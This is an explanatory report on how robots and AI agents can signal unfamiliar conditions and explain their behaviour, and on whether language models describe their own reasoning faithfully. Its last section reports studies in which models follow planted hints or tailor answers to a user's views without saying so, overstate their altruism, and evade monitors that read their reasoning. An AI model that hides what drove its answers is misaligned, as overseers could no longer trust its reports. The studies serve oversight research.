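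A high density doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it, because real sequences have about 600 heads. Similarly, if most patches of a camera image are plain, a density model may give its highest score to a completely blank image, even though a blank image could mean that something is covering the lens.

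The third approach trains several networks separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights, and checks whether they agree. If network m gives the probability pₘ(x) that the path is free, and the average over M networks is p̄(x), their disagreement is

V(x) = (1/M) Σ (pₘ(x) − p̄(x))².

Four networks that output 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 have an average of 0.5 and a disagreement of about 0.18. Four that all output 0.5 have the same average and no disagreement. The training data determine how to treat a familiar but ambiguous image, so the networks should agree that it is uncertain. When an image is unlike the training data, the data don't determine the answer, and each network extrapolates differently.

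But networks trained on the same data can respond the same way to cases the data didn't cover. If none of the training images included a glass door, all four networks might give a probability of 0.98 that a path blocked by one is free. Their agreement would look like good evidence even though all four lack the same experience. Training and running several networks also takes several times as much computation as using one, which may be too much for a small robot.

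### How well do the detectors work?

To test a detector, researchers take a network trained on one collection of images and show it new images from the same collection mixed with images from others. They often report the false-positive rate at 95%, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Most recent work concerns detectors that developers can add to a finished network. Some use only the network's output, for example by treating low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

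*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* compared its method with a range of these detectors, including one based on density and three based on distance, but not with a group of separately trained networks. The researchers report that, on average across six collections of unfamiliar images, their method lowered the false-positive rate by 9.9% on one type of network and by 19.6% on another, compared with the second-best detector. That detector uses distances and works well only when the training examples of different classes form clearly separate clusters.

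An operator can't tell from such a reduction how many unfamiliar images the detector will miss, because a 10% cut could take the rate from 50% to 45% or from 10% to 9%. The share of unfamiliar images in actual use also matters. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 20%, and 20 of the 1,000 images on a trip are unfamiliar. It flags 16 of these and misses 4, but also flags 5% of the 980 familiar images, which is 49 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its 65 warnings concern an unfamiliar image.

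Combining the measures may work better than using one alone, since they have different weaknesses. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a combination of several scores consistently beat existing add-on detectors on small and large image collections. This is the developers' own result, but it fits the view that no single score detects every kind of unfamiliar input.

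Detectors have more trouble when unfamiliar images look like familiar ones. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that the performance of add-on detectors often levels off in such cases on large benchmarks. A network trained on dog breeds may easily reject a photograph of a teapot but accept one of a wolf. Operators are more likely to face cases like the wolf, because a delivery robot encounters thin ice on its usual street more often than it enters a completely different place.

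It is also uncertain how far good benchmark results carry over to real use. *SABRE* (2026), which presents a way to choose detectors on a limited budget, questions the common assumption that a detector's benchmark performance is a stable property that people can rely on after deployment. A hospital or a robotics company would have to retest the detector on its own images, including examples of the unfamiliar conditions it worries about most.

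### Familiar cases can be hard and new ones easy

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of mistakes. Suppose tests of the robot's obstacle network produce these results:

| Conditions | Training images | Correct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day on a road | 5,000 | 71% |
| Clear day on sand | 0 | 98% |

The training record alone can mislead an operator about where a robot will work safely. A robot trained on many images of rain but few of beaches may still miss obstacles in the rain, because drops on the lens can hide them. It may have less trouble on an empty beach, where any obstacle stands out. More training helps with unfamiliar conditions, but the robot may need a wiper to see in the rain.

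The training record still helps the operator interpret these scores, as it would help the rider choosing between two self-driving cars. The network never trained on sand, so if all the sand tests were on one empty beach, the 98% is weak evidence of how well it would work on a crowded one.

Stefani and colleagues make a similar point about tests in their work on full combinations. A test scenario can fall in the right band without exposing a fault, because the fault also has to affect the calculation and then change the output. They conclude that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. For example, two near-collisions may fall in the same bands for altitude and closing speed, yet one may end well and the other badly.

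### Blind spots after training in simulation

Distance, density and disagreement all fail if the system receives the same input in two situations that call for different actions. Agents that learn in simulation are especially prone to this, because the simulator may leave out something that matters in the real world. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies cases in which an agent lacks the features it needs to tell situations apart.

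A robot trained in a simulator without glass doors may learn to describe its surroundings by the distance to the nearest thing its camera can see. It then describes a glass door and an open corridor the same way, and any score calculated from this description must be the same for both. The robot can't discover the problem by examining its own experience, so the information has to come from another source.

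Ramakrishnan and colleagues find an agent's blind spots using feedback from an oracle, a source of correct actions such as a human expert. The expert may demonstrate the task or correct the agent while it works, and software learns from this feedback to predict where else the agent will have blind spots. The feedback is noisy because the agent may describe a safe situation and a dangerous one in the same way. For example, the expert may let a robot drive on in one corridor that appears clear, but stop it in another that looks the same to the robot. The software first combines these conflicting labels into an estimate for each description, then generalises to situations the expert has not seen. It also has to correct for the rarity of blind spots, since a program that always predicted "no blind spot" would usually be right.

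Demonstrations can mislead the software in two ways. The expert may never enter the situations the robot gets into. The expert may also go left around a table where the robot goes right, and the difference would look like a mistake even though both routes are fine. Corrections avoid these problems, but the robot has to make its mistakes, or come close to them, while someone is watching.

Suppose the expert had to stop the robot in 4 of 50 corridors that its sensors showed as clear, so the estimated risk is 8%. If a collision wastes 100 minutes of work and calling a person takes one minute, the robot should call, because driving on would waste eight minutes on average. But it would have to call at every apparently clear corridor, and 46 of the 50 calls would be unnecessary. The software can estimate how often such corridors are blocked, but it can't identify which ones. To tell them apart,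 the robot needs another sensor, such as one that detects glass by sound.

### Wording the result for an operator

A raw score such as "divergence 1.04" or "disagreement 0.18" is of little use to someone who has to decide whether to send a robot out. Developers could translate each measure into a sentence that claims no more than the number supports:

| Measure | Example result | Possible wording |
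|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 of 3 pairs missing | "This robot has trained in rain and at night, but never in rain at night." |
| Distance | Greater than for 99% of familiar test images | "This view is less like the training images than 99 in 100 views from the test drives." |
| Density | Lower than for 98% of familiar test images | "Scenes like this were rare in training." |
| Disagreement | 3 of 5 networks answer "free" | "Five versions of the software disagree. Three find the path free and two find it blocked." |
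| Blind spots | 4 corrections in 50 corridors | "In corridors that looked clear to the robot, a person had to stop it 4 times out of 50." |

The wording for combinations of conditions is probably the most useful before a trip, because an operator can compare it with the weather forecast. Distance, density and disagreement are available only once the sensors are running. They can show that a robot's view is unusual, but not whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens or a parade.

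A single figure such as "training coverage: 95%" would be a poor way to report any of these measures, since many people would read it as a 95% chance of success. Experiments are needed to learn how people respond to such warnings, but developers can avoid this confusion before running them.

### What datasheets and model cards add

Some facts about a system's training can't be calculated from its inputs. Developers can record them in a datasheet, which accompanies a dataset and describes who collected it, why, where and when, how people labelled it, and what they left out. A model card accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and how the model performed in tests under different conditions or for different groups of people.

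If every night image in a robot's training came from the same car park, a distance measure would rate that car park as very familiar but would not show that the training covered only one place at night. A datasheet can list the location, and can also record that a simulator produced the images or that the collectors stopped work in heavy rain. EASA wants developers to be able to trace their data back to the source, and warns of errors that arise when all data come from one source or when the cameras used in development differ from those in operation.

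A model card can also rule out a use for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask developers what a system should not be used for. Images of a hospital corridor might closely resemble the training data of a network that counts people in a park, but the network's developers may never have checked whether it recognises patients in beds.

These documents depend on their authors' knowledge and honesty. Developers can't list a gap that nobody has noticed, and if they keep their training data secret, as some developers of language models do, readers can check little. The documents also can't account for changes during use, such as a lens getting dirty halfway through a trip. But software can use some of their contents during operation. If, according to its model card, nobody has tested a robot below freezing, the robot can display that warning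 when its thermometer reads below freezing.

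## How can a system identify the conditions that drive its behaviour?

An operator can't tell from a robot's training record which conditions change the robot's behaviour. Records of past trips can show which conditions accompany trouble, but avoiding a condition that doesn't cause the trouble won't help.

### Dividing the credit for a prediction

SHAP values, which MindfuL used to explain its predictions, divide the credit for a model's output among its input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them from a game theory method for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, adds the case's known feature values one at a time, and records how each changes the expected prediction.

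Suppose a program predicts a delivery robot's chance of success from the weather and the time of day:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 96% | 88% |
| Rain | 84% | 52% |

If the four situations are equally common, the average prediction is 80%. The prediction for a rainy night is 28 points lower, and the SHAP values divide these 28 points between rain and night.

Adding rain first lowers the expected prediction from 80% to 68%, the average of 84% and 52%. Adding night then lowers it to 52%, so rain gets −12 points and night −16. In the opposite order, night lowers the prediction from 80% to 70% and rain lowers it to 52%, so night gets −10 and rain −18. The SHAP values are the averages over both orders, −15 for rain and −13 for night, which add up to −28.

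For n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, both weights are 1/2. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up credits has three properties they consider desirable. The credits must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get none, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes to give that feature more influence.

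A feature can get credit even if the model ignores it. Suppose another program predicts 90% success in dry weather and 60% in rain, and it rains half the time, so the average prediction is 75%. The data also include whether passers-by carry umbrellas, which they do exactly when it rains. On a rainy day, whichever of the two features is considered first accounts for the whole 15-point drop from the average, because umbrellas reveal the rain. Averaged over both orders, rain and umbrellas get −7.5 points each.

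Many tools simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. Rain then gets all 15 points and umbrellas get none, which is correct for this program. But the calculation then includes scenes that never occur, such as umbrellas on a dry day, and a model's predictions for such scenes may be meaningless.

Even a correct SHAP value measures how much a condition contributed to the program's prediction, not how much it affected the robot's success. If the program had learned to rely on umbrellas instead of rain, umbrellas would correctly have a large SHAP value, but the robot would do no better if everyone closed them. SHAP values also account only for differences from the average prediction. If all the recorded trips took place at night, "night" would have a SHAP value of zero, however much the darkness hindered the robot.

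### Seven measures from an agent's runs

SRI International developed a toolkit under its CAML contract that looks for influencing conditions in an agent's own estimates. Sequeira and colleagues first tried it in 2022 on a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, with five measures. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, describe seven, which the software calculates at every step of a run and scales to lie between −1 and 1:

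| Measure | What the software calculates | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The total future reward the agent expects | How close the agent is to its goal |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent prefers some actions to others | Where a person's guidance could help |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value is rising or falling | A sudden setback |
| Incongruity | The gap between the expected value and what followed | An unexpected event |
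| Riskiness | The gap between good and bad actions | Where a wrong move would be costly |
| Stochasticity | The spread of the agent's predictions of future reward | Unpredictable surroundings |
| Familiarity | The agreement between separately trained models that predict what happens next | Missing experience |

Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its highest possible value. An agent that is equally likely to take any of four actions has a confidence of −1. If it is equally likely to take either of two actions and never takes the other two, its confidence is 0. If it is certain to take one action, its confidence is 1.

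Incongruity is

rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

divided by the range of rewards in the task. Here V is the agent's estimate of future reward, rₜ is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and a robot expected 50 points, then received 2 and now expects 30, the result before scaling is −18. Something has gone worse than expected.

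For agents with Q-values, the toolkit measures riskiness as the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which is also the score HIGHLIGHTS uses. For agents with only action probabilities, it uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that this second measure may identify situations in which one action is especially bad, but it can miss them. If three actions are equally likely and the agent never takes the fourth because it is fatal, the gap is zero, which is the lowest possible riskiness.

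### What the toolkit found

Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent for each of three tasks and recorded 1,000 runs of each agent. The first played Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The second controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The third commanded an army in StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy command centre. It succeeded in 36% of its runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

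Hopper performed best of the three agents, but its average confidence was very low, at −0.8, while the StarCraft agent's was about 0. The toolkit calculates confidence differently for Hopper's continuous movements, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, an operator who used confidence to predict success would have chosen the wrong agent. Confidence is more informative within a run. Hopper's confidence in controlling its foot rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

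For Breakout, the software averaged each measure over a run and grouped runs with similar averages. A standard criterion gave 14 groups, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five as the best balance between the number of groups and their sizes. One group of 190 runs covered late stages of the game, in which the agent failed to hit the last few bricks. A developer could use this to decide what the agent should practise.

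Two other groups are less impressive than they look, because almost any measure would group their runs together. All 70 runs in one lasted exactly 740 steps and scored 359 points, and all 63 in the other lasted 166 steps and scored 37. The agent had evidently repeated the same sequence of play within each group.

To find out what influenced the measures in StarCraft, Sequeira and Gervasio described each moment with 529 features, such as the health of both armies and the orders each type of unit had received. They then trained sets of small decision trees to predict each measure from the features, and calculated SHAP values for the trees. The agent's value estimate depended most on the distance to the enemy and its command centre, the health of both armies, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. The trees predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity poorly, so the researchers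 left out those two measures.

The reported accuracy for the other measures may be too high. Sequeira and Gervasio randomly set aside 20% of the time steps for testing, rather than whole runs, so most test steps had close neighbours from the same run in the training data.

The toolkit also picks out moments when a measure is unusually high or low. In one run, the agent's confidence in commanding its aircraft suddenly dropped around step 85. The video and the SHAP values showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre as the ground troops started fighting enemy soldiers. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the aircraft had to help the troops. They suggest keeping ground troops out of fights when aircraft are available, or retraining the agent to do so.

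This advice assumes that the ground battle caused the drop in confidence. But the SHAP values explain the trees' predictions, and the trees learned only which features tend to accompany low confidence. Some of those features describe the agent's own orders, which could change when confidence drops because both have the same cause. The researchers could have restarted the game just before step 85, removed the enemy soldiers and checked whether confidence still dropped. They report no such test.

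### How ordinary users judged agents from such moments

Sequeira and Gervasio address their toolkit to experts who design agents, and they did not run a user study of either version. They had tested an earlier set of measures on ordinary users in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used those measures to choose video clips of three agents playing Frogger. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it crossed the road too cautiously. The third was penalised so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river.

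They recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, judged where each player spent time and needed practice, and rated whether it could reach high levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the three agents' relative ratings with their real relative performance. On the scale they used, 0 means a perfect match and 1 the greatest possible difference:

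| Situations in the clips | Reaches high levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The first three kinds of summary all had four clips, so the mixture did better without being longer. Showing one clip of every type worked poorly and left people least confident, perhaps because half of the clips showed rare or uncertain moments. With so many kinds of summary and only three agents, some of the good matches could be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense, since an operator needs to see both a robot's normal work and its unusual moments.

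None of the summaries made clear why the third agent failed. People thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main problem was jumping onto logs. The scoring for this question was also flawed because it used the number of deaths in each area to measure where an agent needed practice. This agent never died in the river because it never entered it, so a correct answer of "the river" would have lowered the score.

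### Splitting a Q-value by its aims

If a developer has given an agent several kinds of reward, the software can keep them apart. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Suppose a delivery robot gains points for speed and loses points for damage. It can take a wet shortcut or a dry detour:

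| Action | Speed | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | −50 | 40 |
| Detour | 60 | −5 | 55 |

The robot takes the detour, which scores 55 points, compared with 40 for the other route. The detour loses 30 points for speed but gains 45 for avoiding damage, so the robot chose it to avoid damage. An operator who saw only the totals might have thought that the detour was faster.

The explanation is faithful because the robot adds up these same numbers to choose its action. But it doesn't show what in the scene led the robot to expect damage, and the expectation may be wrong. The method also works only if the rewards divide into kinds people understand and the agent learns separate Q-values for them during training.

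In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether such numbers help people recognise an agent's priorities. Participants saw situations chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half the participants saw video clips, and the other half saw still images with bars showing the parts of the Q-values. They then judged which of two rewards mattered more to the agent, or whether it was indifferent between them. The analysis included 127 people for a driving task with four agents and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man with three.

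People who saw the bars gave significantly more correct answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man. With the bars, choosing situations with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 55% with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random situations, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone. But the uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap widely.

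Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured reward decomposition, because it asked about the priorities that the bars display. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the right answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which gave people with bars a further advantage. The studies show that people can read the bars, but not that they can use them to predict an agent's next move or to decide when to overrule it. Better answers also didn't consistently lead to higher ratings of confidence or satisfaction.

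In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people without training in computer science or AI to predict an agent's choices in a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. Three groups then received explanations in the form of reward bars, saliency maps or both, while a fourth received neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

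People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across the four groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.01), and saliency maps had a weaker one that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But the explanations didn't reliably improve predictions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

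The reward bars did help people find a fault. Eight people noticed that the agent expected large penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. During training, the agent had sometimes chosen actions at random to explore the game and had hit its own side. Its Q-values still included the penalties for these accidents, although it no longer acted at random. The bars accurately showed the agent's mistaken expectation, which is what a developer needs to find such a fault.

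### Changing the picture and changing the scene

Software can make a saliency map by blurring or covering one part of an image at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changes. Anderson and colleagues' version changed whole objects, for example by turning an enemy into a friend. Both maps show which changes affect the output, but not how the agent uses the changed part of the scene.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different action, such as "had the road been dry, the robot would have taken the shortcut". In the example above, dry ground might reduce the expected damage on the shortcut from 50 points to 10, which would raise the shortcut's total to 80, above the detour's. To check such a statement, the software must recalculate the agent's choice in the changed scene. Other changes, such as a faster battery charge or a blocked detour, might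 also have changed the choice.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed game scenes to test claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

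Blurring part of an image creates a picture the game could never produce, so we may learn little about normal play from the agent's response. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and had the game generate the new image. They tested three hypotheses, using one agent for Breakout and another for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

In Breakout, the map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere along the wall. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, and it did not follow the tunnel when they moved the ball and paddle too. The highlighting therefore depended on location and was not a general sign of aiming at tunnels. The agent may still have aimed at the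 original tunnel, since the experiment did not measure where it sent the ball.

In Amidar, the maps highlighted the on-screen score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, often because it died earlier, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The maps correctly showed that the agent used the display, which an operator would want to know, but they didn't show when a change to the display would do harm.

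The researchers also had the impression that enemies lit up more as they came closer to the player, but measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent link. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. Septon and colleagues later preferred reward decomposition, partly out of a similar concern that saliency maps, which are made after training, may not accurately reflect how the agent makes decisions. Participants in Huber and colleagues' earlier study had also gained little from such maps.

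### Telling a cause from a correlation

An operator can judge an explanation by asking what its developers changed to produce it. SRI's clusters and SHAP values come from records, so they show only which conditions occur with low confidence or other unusual measures. They are useful for finding conditions that nobody thought to test. Saliency maps and checked counterfactuals come from changing the agent's input, so they reveal causes, but only of one output in one scene. Reward decomposition shows which expected rewards caused a choice, but not which features of the scene caused those expectations.

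Suppose a report says that a robot slows down at night because of rain. The developers replay 100 rainy night trips in a simulator, and the robot slows down on 80 of them. They then remove the falling rain but leave the road wet, and it slows down on 78. When they also dry the road, it slows down on 15. The wet road is therefore the main cause. The developers would find it almost impossible to separate its effect from that of the falling rain using ordinary records.

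The simulator has to reproduce whatever the robot's sensors respond to, such as reflections on the road, or the test may identify the wrong cause. If the result holds on a real street, the operator can plan for delays after the rain has stopped and on dry evenings just after street cleaning.

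## Can a language model describe its own strategy and limits?

An operator can ask a large language model to explain what it did, whereas a delivery robot's developers may need a simulator and hundreds of trips to find out why the robot slows down. A model that has just edited a company's payroll software can describe its plan in ordinary words, give a reason for every change and estimate its probability of success. This differs from SySLLM, which used a language model to describe other agents.

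The model generates this description like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. It learned to do this from a huge collection of human writing, and its developers then trained it further to give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. People usually give sensible reasons when they write about their work, so a model can learn to do the same, even if nobody ever compares its reasons with its activations. The network that explained the Frogger moves had the same weakness, and it also had no connection to the player whose moves it explained. A language model's description comes from the network that did the work, so it could draw on information that no outside observer has.

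### Before, during and after the work

Suppose an operator asks a model to fix a login error, and the model writes that it will reproduce the error and then change only the session timer. The operator can later check this plan against the list of files the model changed. General promises are harder to check. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' claims about their own altruism with their behavior in tests. On average, the models overstated their altruism by 11.9 percentage points, though the gap ranged from a 17.3-point understatement to a 33-point overstatement. A model's promise to work carefully could be inaccurate in the same way.

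Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so these steps can influence the answer. But the network also does a great deal of computation between words, and the step that determines the answer may never appear in the text.

An explanation the model gives after answering can't have influenced the answer. The model can construct it from the conversation, as an outsider could, by choosing reasons that fit. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

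Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, measures how closely the input features an explanation emphasises match those that drove the decision. She found that this agreement is largely independent of accuracy, so a model that is usually right doesn't necessarily give the real reasons for its decisions. Further training improved the agreement without making the model less accurate.

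### Planting a hint

In a common test of written reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The AI company Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness.

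Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
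|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most on the professor. The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model mentioned the professor's belief but argued for the same answer from chemistry, the two methods would probably score it differently. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the keyword search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

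For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. Because the results differ so much, a single percentage is weak evidence of how completely a model reports its reasons. Some of the switches may not even be due to the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and when a model is close to choosing a different answer, any change to the prompt can make it switch, sometimes to the hinted answer. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for the model to report.

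Young also searched the final answers for keywords. On average, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the cause may be simpler. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply may contain no reasons. Either way, an operator who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

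*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it can leave out one influence and still contain steps that helped produce the answer. Similarly, a doctor's notes may describe a diagnosis correctly without mentioning the colleague who suggested it. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning worthless, but the patient would want to know about the suggestion if the colleague was wrong.

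Training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. The reward did not depend on whether the models' written steps matched the process that produced the answer.

### When the influence comes from a file or an email

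Exam questions with planted hints are unlike most office work, in which a model reads emails, notes and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them from 2026, in situations closer to office work. In one, the model had to respond to a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as emails retrieved by a program. This information was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the user's views.

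The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

unreported adoption = F × (1 − R),

where F is the share of answers that take the user's side and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half of the answers take the user's side and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, unreported adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

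For all 15 models, unreported adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. Among answers that took the user's side, models also recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the user's views. Some of this could be coincidence, because each topic had only two sides. A model that ignored the email would still sometimes agree with the user and would have no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model hadn't committed to a side when it lacked the information, but they couldn't rule out coincidence.

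Asking for better reporting didn't reliably help. When the researchers told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the difference between tools and messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of those seven, it shrank partly because the models more often adopted information from the user's message without reporting it.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers tailored to the user. Access to the written reasoning helped it slightly when the information about the user was in the user's message, but not measurably when that information came from a tool. An operator who supervises an agent by reading its reasoning may therefore miss the influence of a document the agent opened on its own.

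According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

### Checking self-reports against activations

Researchers can also change a model's internal state themselves and see whether the model reports the change. In concept injection, which the researcher Jack Lindsey used in 2025, they find a pattern of activations v that accompanies a concept, such as writing in capital letters. They add it to the model's activations h while it processes an unrelated request:

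h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt stays the same, so the model can't find the concept by reading it.

In one version of the question, given in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a researcher tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. In Lindsey's test with capital letters, the model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept", according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model made such reports in only some trials. But Lindsey's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026).

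A correct report isn't enough to show that a model can observe itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four conditions for introspection from Lindsey. The report must be accurate, the internal state must have caused it, and the model must not have worked out the answer from text it had already written. The report must also come from a representation of the internal state, not from a direct translation of that state into words.

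The last condition is difficult to test. Injecting the pattern for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely in almost any reply, including the answer to a question about injected thoughts, so the model could name the concept correctly without observing anything about itself. This effect doesn't easily explain how the model notices that there was an injection, because the pattern for "ocean" has no direct link to the idea of being injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with this argument.

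A model that notices an injection may be detecting only that something is unusual. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected a disturbance but couldn't reliably identify its content. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* adds that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

In other cases, models don't report a state that affects their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) studies a model given an internal state that represents pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable in the activations where the model forms its answer. Yet when asked about the state in various ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case, where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often. After training, the model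 could name the state without error, so the information was available to it.

Training could therefore make self-reports more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also finds that models have more introspective ability than ordinary prompts bring out. But to train a model this way, developers need to know the right answer. They know it for a state they injected themselves, but not for the strategy a model used to repair a payroll program.

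### Stated chances of success

An operator may care less about a model's reasons than about whether it will finish the job. If a model's estimates are well calibrated, it completes 70% of the tasks for which it estimates a 70% chance of success. Calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful. A model that completes 35% of its tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it estimated a 35% chance for every task, but the operator wouldn't learn which tasks to assign it.

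For this, the estimates also have to separate successes from failures. Researchers measure the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀),

where c₁ is the estimate for the success and c₀ the estimate for the failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. At these levels, a model can have to withhold many correct answers to avoid giving wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

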